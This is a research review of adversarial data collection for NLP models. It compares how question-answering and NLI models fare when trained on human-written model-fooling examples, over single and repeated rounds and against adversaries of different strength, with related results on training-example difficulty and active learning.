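Few teams would train a question-answering model on adversarial questions alone, because they usually have ordinary data already. Kaushik and colleagues therefore added each of their new sets to the original 23,100 examples and repeated the tests. As before, models trained with the added adversarial questions tended to do better on adversarial tests than those trained with added standard questions, but worse on ordinary questions from other domains.

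RoBERTa did better on BioASQ, SearchQA and RelationExtraction (a dataset of questions generated from templates) when it trained on the original data alone than when it trained on any of the mixtures, even though the mixtures contained all of the original data plus thousands of new questions. The mixtures with standard questions also did worse, so writing questions to fool a model can't be the only cause.

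One possible explanation is that the original questions came from people searching Google, who didn't have the answer in front of them. Both groups of crowdworkers did, and questions written that way tend to borrow words from the passage and ask about whatever it mentions. Adding them may have made RoBERTa less suited to questions like the original ones, which were closer to some of the outside tests.

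In the two studies where mixing worked well, the ordinary data came from SQuAD, whose writers also had the passage in view. In *Models in the Loop*, adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to both the adversarial and standard sets raised both MRQA averages and left the adversarial mixture four points ahead (60.1 against 56.1). The 2,000 adversarial questions alone gave a higher average, 58.8, than 4,000 ordinary ones. On SQuAD itself, the adversarial questions alone led to a slightly lower score than the standard ones (85.0 against 85.7), but after mixing, the adversarial version scored slightly higher (89.3 against 88.9).

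*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports results for a much larger mixture. It compares RoBERTa trained on the 87,599 questions of SQuAD with RoBERTa trained on those plus the 30,000 training questions from *Beat the AI*. The additional questions raised the model's average score on both halves of the MRQA collection. On the half that includes SQuAD, average F1 rose from 60.9 to 64.2.

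About half of that increase came from *Natural Questions*, where F1 rose from 58.5 to 68.7. NewsQA hardly changed (57.5 to 58.0) and neither did SQuAD (90.4 to 90.2). The ten-point gain on real search queries is striking because people wrote the adversarial questions to defeat a model. Perhaps writers trying to fool a model avoid repeating the passage's words, since that makes the answer easy to find, and their questions therefore look more like those of someone who hasn't read the passage. If so, adversarial questions would correct a particular fault of SQuAD, and there would be less for them to correct in data that started out as search queries.

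However, this comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training data. RoBERTa had a third more data in the mixed condition, and there was no version with 30,000 additional ordinary questions. More ordinary questions might have added little, since the extra questions were about the same passages as SQuAD's, and the training set already had nearly 88,000 questions about those passages. But this is an assumption, and the four matched rows from *Models in the Loop* are better evidence that adversarial questions can improve a mixture.

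Whether adversarial questions help a team that already has ordinary data seems to depend on what those data lack. A good test is to train one model with the adversarial questions and one without, then compare them on a sample of the questions that users actually ask. Scores on an adversarial test are a poor guide here, because they rose in both studies, while scores on ordinary questions rose in one and fell in the other.

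### Do the findings carry over to large language models?

Kaushik and colleagues studied one task and one round of question writing, using models current in 2019 and 2020 that could answer only by marking a span in a passage. Later rounds against a retrained adversary might produce different questions, a possibility that a 20-round experiment on NLI has since examined. Today's language models can answer most questions of this type before any fine-tuning, so they learn less about the task from a few thousand additional examples, though that training can still change how they behave on other material.

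No study seems to have randomly assigned people to write either standard or adversarial questions and then trained a current large language model on them. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge Dynamic Adversarial Question Generation* (2024) presents an interface in which people write adversarial questions with a language model's help, but only suggests training on such questions as later work. In *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026), a program looks for a model's weaknesses in a specialist field and writes questions aimed at them. Training on these questions substantially improved the reasoning of smaller language models, but no people wrote questions for comparison.

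There is more research on how difficult training examples should be, and it offers a partial explanation for results like Kaushik and colleagues'. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics and science problems by the length of their worked solutions, because longer solutions usually mean harder problems. They fine-tuned a small mathematical language model on the easiest, middle or hardest third of each of three datasets. The middle third was best for one dataset, with 68.3% correct on a mathematics test, compared with 61.1% for the easiest third and 61.7% for the hardest. The easiest third was best for the other two. On the science dataset, training on the easiest third gave 53.4%, compared with 41.2% for the hardest.

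The best level of difficulty depended on how much data there was. With a small training set, removing the hardest tenth of the examples improved the results. With a large one, removing them made the results worse, and it was better to remove the easiest tenth. Liu and colleagues explain this by splitting a model's shortfall on a test into two parts:

shortfall on the test ≈ generalization gap + extrapolation gap

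The generalization gap is what a model fails to learn about the kind of example it trains on because it has seen too few. It grows as the examples get harder and shrinks with more data. The extrapolation gap comes from the difference between the training examples and the test, so it is large when the training problems are easy and the test is hard.

To check this, the team generated arithmetic problems whose difficulty it could set exactly by the number of operations. A model trained on too few very hard problems got worse at every difficulty level, including easy problems it could previously solve. BERT's poor results on ordinary questions after training on BERT-fooling ones look similar. If the same explanation applies, training on adversarial questions would leave a small extrapolation gap on adversarial tests and a larger one on ordinary tests, and a model would need more adversarial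 questions than ordinary ones to learn the same amount.

The account fits less well with *Models in the Loop*, where adversarial questions helped even though there were only 2,000. One possible explanation is that those questions were only moderately hard, since a strong model could answer 98% of them. Liu and colleagues found that difficulty depends on the model, and that a stronger model benefits from a wider range of difficulty. But a model can also fail on a question because the wording is ambiguous or odd, and the length of a worked solution doesn't measure that.

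The training method also matters. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. Training on the 10% of problems that the model failed most often improved performance by up to 47%, compared with 3 to 15% for easy problems. Only the models trained on hard problems made meaningful gains on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition used as an outside test.

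Pikus and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO works. The model learns from differences between its attempts at a problem, so it stops learning from that problem once every attempt succeeds, which happens quickly on easy problems. In ordinary fine-tuning, which both question-answering experiments used, the model learns from the reference answer whether or not it could already produce it. Hard examples could therefore help more in reinforcement learning than they did for BERT. However, the hard problems in this experiment came from existing collections that were not written to fool anyone, so they may not have the skewed subject matter or contrived wording that adversarial writing can produce.

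## Do the benefits appear after many rounds?

In the longest experiment of this kind, adversarial data eventually gave better results than ordinary data, but only after several rounds and only on paragraphs that the model had already trained on. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, by Wallace, Williams and colleagues, reports the experiment. It was partly a response to Kaushik and colleagues, who had found that a single round of adversarial questions helped on little except other adversarial questions. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few. They reasoned that retraining the model after each round should keep pushing writers towards new tricks, so the data might eventually cover most of what makes the task hard.

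### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Running 20 rounds on thousands of passages would have taken too much time and money, so the team used the same ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, as the premises in every round. Their topics include how telephones carry sound, Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever experiments and a badly made squirrel cage. A model can improve quickly from one round to the next with so few premises, and the team hoped this would imitate a much larger project running for years. Writers also had only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", because people often disagree about whether a hypothesis is neutral or a contradiction.

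Three groups of crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in parallel, and no one could join more than one group. The first group had no model to fool. The static group wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed. The dynamic group started with the same model, but the team retrained it after each round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 55 per paragraph, for a total of 11,000. Writers in the static and dynamic groups earned a bonus for each confirmed model error.

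Other workers then labelled every hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The team kept a hypothesis if three labellers agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. This check was much stricter than the one used for Adversarial NLI. It left 7,684 hypotheses from the group without a model, 7,102 from the static group and 6,911 from the dynamic group. The dynamic set was about 10% smaller than the set written without a model, which put it at a slight disadvantage.

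To compare the three sets, the team fine-tuned the original RoBERTa model on each group's data up to each round, using five random seeds each time. The main test was about 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs. Three of the authors wrote 680 of them, and five other researchers who had published on NLI or on misleading patterns in data wrote the other 320. None of them had a model to fool. One hypothesis is that Faraday's wife was named Margaret Hastwell, which the paragraph gives as his mother's name.

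This is a fairer test than one made of model errors. It may still slightly favour adversarial data, because the experts aimed for difficult examples and took some inspiration from the categories Williams and colleagues created to annotate Adversarial NLI.

### Ordinary data led for the first four rounds

Models trained on ordinary data were the most accurate over the first four rounds. Their accuracy soon levelled off after that, while models trained on either kind of adversarial data kept improving. By round 20, the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The best dynamic model reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies roughly 79% for ordinary data, and the static model scored between the two. People scored 93.2%, so RoBERTa was still well behind after training on close to 700 examples about each paragraph.

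Wallace and colleagues compared the final models using McNemar's test, which considers only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Two equally good models should each get about half of those items right. The dynamic model beat the ordinary one by a margin that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The dynamic model also beat the static one, and the static one beat the ordinary one, by margins that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Having a model to fool and retraining that model therefore both seem to have helped.

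These tests account for chance in the selection of test items but not of writers. The team ran each method once, with 104 to 121 workers, and does not report assigning them to groups at random. The most informative comparison is between the static and dynamic groups, because both had a live model and a bonus for fooling it, and they differed mainly in whether the model changed.

Workers also fooled the dynamic model less often over the 20 rounds, while the static model's fooling rate stayed roughly constant. The static group serves as a control, which Adversarial NLI lacked. If the workers had simply lost interest or skill, the static model's fooling rate should have fallen too.

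Each dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still argue that a few dynamic examples are better value than many ordinary ones. Their argument depends on the plateau, because buying twice as many ordinary examples achieves little once such data have stopped raising accuracy.

The same reasoning favours ordinary data when the budget is small. Four dynamic rounds would cost about as much as eight ordinary ones, and after four rounds ordinary data gave better results even in equal amounts. The twofold cost estimate may also be too low for a longer project, since Kiela and colleagues expect costs to rise in later rounds as models become harder to fool.

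### Why later rounds might add something new

Two hypotheses from round 20 show the difference the team hoped for. A writer with no model to fool wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret", which restates a fact from the paragraph. A writer in the dynamic group fooled the model with "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts." To see that this is true, a reader has to notice that Faraday's father was one of ten children and infer that the other nine were Michael's aunts and uncles.

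The team checked whether the three sets differed in this way overall, after cutting the two larger sets to the size of the dynamic set.

| Measure | No model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
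| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

Similarity is the BLEU score, which measures how much the examples share word sequences, so a lower number means more varied examples. Syntactic complexity is the average number of left branches on the path to each word in a diagram of the sentence's grammar.

The word counts are weaker evidence of variety than they look. The dynamic hypotheses were 20% longer than the ordinary ones but contained only about 8% more distinct words and 10% more distinct two-word sequences. The similarity score is better evidence, but by that measure the static examples were slightly more alike than the ordinary ones and still trained a better model, so varied wording can't be the whole explanation.

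The change over time fits the proposed mechanism more closely. Syntactic complexity rose over the rounds in the dynamic group but stayed about level in the other two, so writers seem to have written more complicated sentences as the model improved. The dynamic data also contained fewer known annotation artifacts than the ordinary data. But the experiment doesn't show which of these properties, if any, produced the higher accuracy.

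Wallace and colleagues think that models struggle to learn from a small set of varied and difficult examples but eventually benefit from a large one. This would explain why ordinary data gave better results early on. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for mathematics problems, where a model needs more training examples when those examples are hard.

### The gain was limited to the same ten paragraphs

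The dynamic data also helped a model that the writers had never faced. ALBERT, a newer model than RoBERTa, scored 69.1% on the expert test after training on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER. Further training on the ordinary, static and dynamic sets raised its score to 83.1%, 84.6% and 85.8% respectively. The order is the same as for RoBERTa, but the dynamic data's lead over ordinary data was only 2.7 points, about half the gap that RoBERTa's results imply. Ordinary data alone had raised ALBERT's score by 14 points, so most of the improvement came from training on examples about these paragraphs, however they were collected.

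Twenty rounds of adversarial writing improved RoBERTa's answers to new hypotheses about the ten paragraphs, but produced no measurable gain on other texts. The team tested the final RoBERTa models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues built to expose word-overlap assumptions, and on the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, whose texts come from genres missing from MultiNLI's training data. All three models scored about the same as each other and as the RoBERTa model they had started from.

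One possible reason is that a model can learn a lot about ten paragraphs without getting better at inference. Several hundred examples about Faraday's childhood can teach it who Margaret Hastwell was, which helps with the test item about his wife. Writers in the dynamic group may have covered more of the less obvious facts, since the model would already have learned the obvious ones. That would help only with hard questions about Faraday's family.

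The result is also only weak evidence that adversarial data can't transfer. The starting model had already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER, which together contain around a million examples. Seven thousand more examples about ten paragraphs were unlikely to change its performance on other texts, whatever method people used to write the examples. Wallace and colleagues suggest that running the same process on many more paragraphs could make models more robust generally, but no one seems to have run 20 rounds on that scale.

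These findings are compatible with the single-round randomized study, which also found no general advantage for adversarial data in other domains. The early rounds of the 20-round experiment, in which ordinary data did better, also resemble that study's single round. The new finding is that adversarial data can help on non-adversarial examples about familiar texts if collection continues long enough.

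But the number of rounds can't be all that matters. Each question set in the randomized study was larger than everything the dynamic group produced in 20 rounds, but its questions were spread thinly over thousands of passages. Thorough coverage of each paragraph could explain the dynamic group's later success as much as retraining the adversary could.

*Models in the Loop* fits this pattern less well, because its adversarial questions were already ahead after one round of only 2,000. However, its adversary had trained on earlier adversarial questions and was very hard to fool, so it resembled a late-round model more than a first-round one. If the adversary's strength is what matters, a team could start with a strong adversary and skip the early rounds. A direct test would hold the number of examples fixed and vary only the adversary's earlier training.

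A five-round experiment gives another reason to doubt that variety and difficulty are enough for transfer. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists encourage writers to produce new kinds of NLI example, without asking them to fool a model. After each round, the linguists looked for patterns in the data and changed the instructions. They banned words that had become too predictive of a label and paid small bonuses for meeting challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no words with the premise.

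Models scored five points lower on these writers' data than on data from a control group that had no such guidance, and the writers' vocabulary became more varied in later rounds. Training on their data did not make models more accurate on adversarial examples or on other datasets. The premises came from the archive of *Slate* magazine, so the writers were not limited to a few paragraphs.

### How many rounds are worth running?

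Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out what repeated rounds can guarantee in an idealized case. In each round, researchers train a model that errs on at most a share ε of the current data, writers find all of its errors, and the next dataset mixes the original data in equal parts with each set of errors found so far. The models from all the rounds then decide each answer by majority vote. Suppose the first model errs on a share ε of cases. Its errors make up half of the second dataset, so the second model, which errs on at most ε of the whole, can err on at most 2ε of that half. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of cases. With a third model, the majority vote has an error on the order of ε², which is far below ε when ε is small. But they also proved that for some tasks the error can stay above ε²/8 however many rounds follow,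 because later models can fail on cases that earlier ones got right. Rounds after the third therefore can't guarantee an error of a lower order, although they may still help in a particular case. Nesting one three-round procedure inside another lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³, but needs nine rounds. Randomly labeled cases make the outlook worse, because every model keeps getting them wrong and they come to fill a substantial part of the data.

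This doesn't contradict the gains that the dynamic group made after round four. A round in the theory uncovers every error the model makes, while 550 hypotheses uncover only some of them, so one theoretical round might correspond to many real ones. Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in which a program gave more weight to existing examples that the model had got wrong. The error levelled off above zero even though a perfect solution existed. Human writers can create new examples, so they may get further.

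Early rounds also brought the largest gains in a later study with human writers. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected about 11,000 German examples for hate-speech detection over four rounds, retraining the classifier each time. The classifier's scores rose by 18 to 20 points on their own test and on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases, but fell slightly on ordinary online comments. No group wrote ordinary examples for comparison, so the study can't show whether those would have worked as well.

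One experiment separates the effect of several rounds from that of having more data. Adding 800 examples from the first round to the original training data raised accuracy on HateCheck by 2.8 points, while adding 800 drawn from all four rounds raised it by 9.8 points. But the rounds used different methods. People wrote examples freely in the first round, checked translated English examples in the second, checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had flagged in the third, and edited earlier examples to reverse their labels in the fourth. The benefit could come from changing the method, which a team can do without retraining the adversary.

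When a machine searches for errors in the same way every time, extra rounds may add nothing. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) used an image generator to produce pictures that a model would get wrong. It compared eight rounds of generating and retraining with a single round that used the same amount of data. The first of the eight rounds brought the largest improvement, and the two approaches ended at the same level.

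A fixed method of attack can also stop working. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched automatically for bad answers that would get high scores from a reward model, which rates an assistant's responses during training. After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer succeeded and the researchers stopped.

More rounds can make a model worse if nobody checks the examples. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a language model writes mathematics problems and another learns to solve them. The writer gets the highest reward when the solver's repeated attempts at a problem agree about half the time, and the solver treats its most common answer as correct. The solver's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to a peak of 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

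Much of the trouble came from problems that had no proper answer, for instance because a condition was missing. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among problems selected for having the right apparent difficulty, only 28% were valid, because unanswerable problems also make the solver's answers disagree. This is close to what Shirali and colleagues had predicted for random labels. To check that the invalid problems were doing harm, Li and colleagues repaired the 507 invalid problems in a set of 1,273. Training on the repaired set gave an average score of 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for the original.

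They then added two checks, one that rejected invalid problems and one that rejected repeats of the same underlying task. With both in place, the solver scored highest in round ten, at 51.9%. Its score still collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined only mildly without the check for repeats. In the 20-round NLI experiment, human labellers did the checking, and the team discarded 37% of what the dynamic group wrote. That strictness may be one reason the group's later rounds kept helping.

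## How much does the data depend on the model used to collect it?

A dataset usually outlasts the model that its writers tried to fool, so adversarial questions that mainly exploit one model's quirks lose their value once a better model replaces it. Bartolo and colleagues tested this in *Beat the AI* by running the same procedure against three models of different strength. Part of each dataset's difficulty was specific to the model used to collect it, but training on the questions also helped other models. The adversary's strength mattered more for ordinary questions, which models answered less well after training only on data written against strong adversaries.

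### Three adversaries, one procedure

The weakest adversary, BiDAF, dates from 2017 and lacks the large-scale pretraining of BERT and RoBERTa. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, and writers produced 12,000 questions against each. The last column of the table gives human scores on the test questions, based on one randomly chosen checker per question.

| Adversary | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it | Mean time per task | People's F1 |
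|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 73.7 |

RoBERTa makes far fewer mistakes than BiDAF on SQuAD, yet question writers fooled it almost three-quarters as often as they fooled BiDAF. That comparison counts all attempts, before anyone checked the questions. After adjusting for the share of questions that people could later answer, the fooling rates were roughly 52% for BiDAF, 40% for BERT and 36% for RoBERTa.

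### Some of the difficulty belongs to one training run

Bartolo and colleagues kept only the questions that beat the model used to collect them, so that model's exact-match score on those questions is zero. They then trained ten new copies of each model on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. On the test questions that had beaten the original, the new copies averaged 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. So nearly a fifth of the questions that beat BERT did so because of chance variation in one training run.

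Most of the difficulty remained, though. BERT answers about 75% of ordinary SQuAD questions exactly right, and people answered 63.9% of the questions written to fool BERT exactly right.

Progress on adversarial questions should be measured from the score of a new model trained on ordinary examples, because measuring from zero can make adversarial training data look much more useful than they are. In the randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues, the ELECTRA model used to collect the questions scored zero on those that had fooled it. A new ELECTRA scored 25.9% on them after training on about 14,600 ordinary examples, and only half a point more, 26.4%, after training on the same number of ELECTRA-fooling questions. BERT gained much more from the equivalent change, rising from 8.4% to 34.4%.

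Testing a model on questions written to fool other models shows how much of the difficulty is shared across models. The next table gives F1 scores for models trained on all of SQuAD and no adversarial data.

| Model tested | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |

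BERT did worse on questions written to fool RoBERTa than on questions written to fool BERT itself, so writers who fooled RoBERTa had mostly found things that are hard for both models. But some difficulty is specific to the kind of model. RoBERTa scored 7.6 points higher than BERT on the questions written to fool BERT and 2.2 points lower on those written to fool RoBERTa, so such questions can be an unfair way to rank models.

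### A weak adversary can produce useful training data

Bartolo and colleagues tested how well the training data transfer by fine-tuning each model on 10,000 questions from each adversarial set and, for comparison, on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows RoBERTa's average F1 over ten runs. The DROP and Natural Questions columns cover only questions whose answers can be marked in the passage.

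| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

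RoBERTa scored 39.9 on the questions collected against it after training on the BiDAF set, and 41.0 after training on its own set. That gap is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Training on ordinary SQuAD questions gave only 22.1, so the set collected with BiDAF, a much weaker model, produced about 94% of the improvement that the RoBERTa set did. BERT did slightly better on the same questions after training on the BiDAF set (42.5) than on the RoBERTa set (41.2). In the 20-round NLI experiment, examples written against RoBERTa also helped ALBERT.

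A likely reason is that writers had to avoid the easiest kind of question whichever of the three models they faced. Bartolo and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each set by what a reader needs to do to answer them. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, compared with 8% in the BiDAF set. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in the three adversarial sets, so most of the drop was already present with the weakest model.

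BiDAF learned almost nothing from the questions that had fooled it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on the matching test, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD questions, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9. Training on the full SQuAD data plus all three adversarial sets worked better, but BiDAF still scored below 30 on every adversarial test. BERT and RoBERTa learned well from the same 10,000 questions, probably because they had already learned much of the language involved during pretraining. The usefulness of adversarial data therefore depends on both the model trained on them and the model used to collect them.

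### What a stronger adversary costs

RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD after training on ordinary questions, but 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on questions collected against increasingly strong adversaries. BERT's scores were similar, falling from 82.7 to 80.6, 75.7 and 71.7. On Natural Questions, both models did better after training on the BiDAF set than on SQuAD, but their scores fell when the training questions came from stronger adversaries.

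Bartolo and colleagues suggest that stronger models lead writers to produce less ordinary questions. Questions written against stronger models more often required outside knowledge or combining several facts. Shared wording hardly changed between the three adversarial sets, so it can't be the main reason for the later losses.

Faulty questions may also have contributed, since the RoBERTa questions failed the human check more often than the BiDAF questions. But Bartolo and colleagues point out that a question can fail the check because it is hard, even if nothing is wrong with it. A third possibility is that BERT and RoBERTa were too weak to learn properly from questions chosen to defeat models like them. If so, a stronger model might lose less.

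The loss disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD without them and between 86.5 and 86.7 with any one of the three sets. The ranking of the three sets on adversarial tests also changed. On the questions RoBERTa had answered incorrectly during collection, its score rose from 26.7 to 42.4 with the BiDAF set, 43.7 with the BERT set and 45.9 with the RoBERTa set. A strong adversary is therefore a better choice for a team that already has plenty of ordinary data, though a weaker one is safer if the team would train on adversarial questions alone.

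These mixtures had almost nine ordinary questions for every adversarial one, so the result doesn't show how few ordinary questions would be enough. No version added another 10,000 ordinary questions instead of the adversarial ones, though those seem unlikely to have raised the adversarial scores by nearly as much.

### The two question-answering studies mostly agree

The abstract of *Beat the AI* reports strong generalization to ordinary questions, while Kaushik and colleagues report worse results on most outside datasets. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of adversaries. The most encouraging results in *Beat the AI* come from questions collected with BiDAF as the adversary, and Kaushik and colleagues used no adversary that weak.

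With adversaries of similar strength, training on adversarial questions gave lower SQuAD scores than standard training in both studies. In the randomized study, RoBERTa's F1 was 77.6 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 82.2 after standard training. With ELECTRA as the adversary, the scores were 82.0 and 84.3. The loss with BERT as the adversary was larger in *Beat the AI* (75.1 against 82.8), partly because the standard training questions there came from SQuAD itself, which gave them an advantage on the SQuAD test.

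When BERT was the adversary, most of the drop in score seems to come from keeping only the questions that beat it. When Kaushik and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a random sample of all the questions the same writers produced, whether or not they beat BERT, it scored 81.4 on SQuAD, less than a point below standard training. *Beat the AI* kept only successful questions, so it also discarded a larger share of what people wrote when the adversary was stronger.

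Both studies also found that adversarial training helped on DROP. DROP's question writers worked against BiDAF, and 60% of the DROP questions that Bartolo and colleagues examined ask for a comparison. In their own sets, 11% of the questions written against BiDAF do, compared with 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. BiDAF was probably bad at comparisons, and writers took advantage of that. Training on the BiDAF set gave both BERT and RoBERTa their best DROP scores.

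The questions in the randomized study also reflect the adversary's weaknesses. In samples of 100, 11 of the questions that fooled BERT required numerical reasoning, as did 18 of the random sample from the same writers, but only 7 of the standard questions did. There was no such difference with ELECTRA, where the corresponding counts were 8, 9 and 10. The writers were therefore responding to BERT when they asked more numerical questions, and a team that wants such questions can't count on getting them with every adversary.

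In both studies, adding ordinary questions to the training data protected performance on questions from the same source, but did not reliably protect it elsewhere. In *Beat the AI*, adding SQuAD removed the loss on SQuAD. In the randomized study, adding the original search-based data to the BERT-fooling questions raised RoBERTa's score on new questions of the same kind as that data from 55.1 to 80.0, close to the 80.4 it reached with standard questions plus the same data. On SQuAD, however, RoBERTa scored only 76.9 after training on the BERT-fooling mixture, against 82.7 with the standard one.

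### The same problem in active learning

Researchers who study active learning met this dependence earlier. In active learning, a model looks through a pool of unlabeled texts and selects those that people should label next, in the hope of learning more from each label. A common rule is to select the texts with the highest entropy:

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

where p_j is the probability the model gives to label j. With two labels, a text on which the model is split evenly has an entropy of 0.69, while one on which it is 99% sure has an entropy of 0.06, so people label the first text sooner. In a 2009 survey quoted in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), Burr Settles warned that a training set built this way is tied to the kind of model that selected it, and may be less useful to the kind that comes next.

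Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether data selected by one model is useful for training another, using four text-classification datasets and three different kinds of model. They hid the existing labels, let each model select up to 20% of the texts, and trained every model on every selection. Models trained on their own selections beat models trained on the same number of random texts in 60.9% of cases, but models trained on another model's selection did so in only 37.5%.

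One task was to separate subjective from objective statements. An LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, scored 86.7% when trained on random texts, 87.6% on texts it had selected itself and 85.8% on texts selected by another type of network. These differences are small, but active learning has little point if random selection works just as well. On a second task, finding names in text, training on either model's selections consistently beat training on random texts.

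Transfer between newer models is more dependable. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) concludes that it is generally reasonable to pass such data between pretrained transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa, although on most datasets it works in some cases and fails in others. *Beat the AI* found a similar pattern. BERT and RoBERTa each learned from questions collected using the other, but BiDAF couldn't learn from either set.

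The parallel is limited because in active learning the texts are chosen by the model's uncertainty alone, while in adversarial collection a person invents the question and has their own sense of what is difficult. That could be one reason the BiDAF questions helped RoBERTa so much, when many of the selections in Lowell and colleagues' experiment were worse than random ones for another model.

### Would several adversaries be better than one?

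After the retraining experiment, Bartolo and colleagues recommended using an ensemble of models as the adversary. Writers may face one randomly chosen model on each attempt, as in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI. A stricter rule would require them to beat several models with the same question. If the people writing questions against BERT had also needed to beat a second copy of it, nearly a fifth of the questions they kept would have been rejected, or more if the models' partly correct answers had also counted as correct.

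RoBERTa models trained on the same data as the adversary scored well below chance on the examples from those two rounds, and Nie and colleagues infer that the writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models. BERT's scores suggest that the weaknesses extend beyond RoBERTa. Trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT scored about 29% on both rounds, even though the writers had not faced it in either.

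This shows that examples collected against an ensemble can be hard for many models, but not that using an ensemble made them hard. In *Beat the AI*, questions written against a single RoBERTa model were also hard for BERT. Testing the effect of an ensemble would require writers to work on the same passages against either one model or several, which neither study did.

Copies of one model also share any weaknesses that come from its design. Lowell and colleagues tested a related method, in which a committee of ten models of the same kind, each trained on a different resampling of the data, selects the texts its members disagree about most. By a count of their published classification results, a different kind of model did better when trained on the committee's selections than on randomly selected texts in 15 of 48 cases, compared with 20 of 48 for selections based on one model's entropy. This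 evidence is indirect, because texts that divide a committee aren't the same as texts that fool all its members, but it gives no reason to expect that using more copies of one model will make the data transfer better.

Combining data collected against different models looks more promising. When Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SQuAD plus all three adversarial sets, it scored 52.7 on the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, compared with 45.9 for the best single set. However, the combination had 30,000 adversarial questions and each single set only 10,000, so the improvement may come from quantity. Even with the combined data, each model did worse than the other on the questions written against it, though RoBERTa trailed BERT only slightly.

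### Tests with newer language models

No one seems to have repeated the training comparison from *Beat the AI* with recent language models. The newer studies examine the narrower question of whether test items that fool one model also fool others.

In *ArenaBencher*, Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025) compared feedback from one model with feedback from three. GPT-4o rewrote questions from existing tests, and a program kept the versions that caused the most trouble for models drawn at random from a group of six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Every model's accuracy fell more when three models guided each choice than when one did. The average drop on grade-school mathematics problems was 24 points with one model and 33 with three. On commonsense questions, it was 17 points with one and 24 with three.

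This result may show that using several adversaries finds weaknesses that models share, but it could also arise because the same six models supplied the feedback and were tested. When three models guided each choice, each model influenced about half the items, compared with a sixth when only one did. All six could therefore show larger losses even if they had few weaknesses in common. Testing a seventh model that had supplied no feedback would separate these explanations.

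In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), a program altered prompts until Llama 3.1 8B failed. The failures carried over to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been used in the search. The test used only 15 prompts and two models from the same family, so it provides little evidence about transfer between models from different developers.

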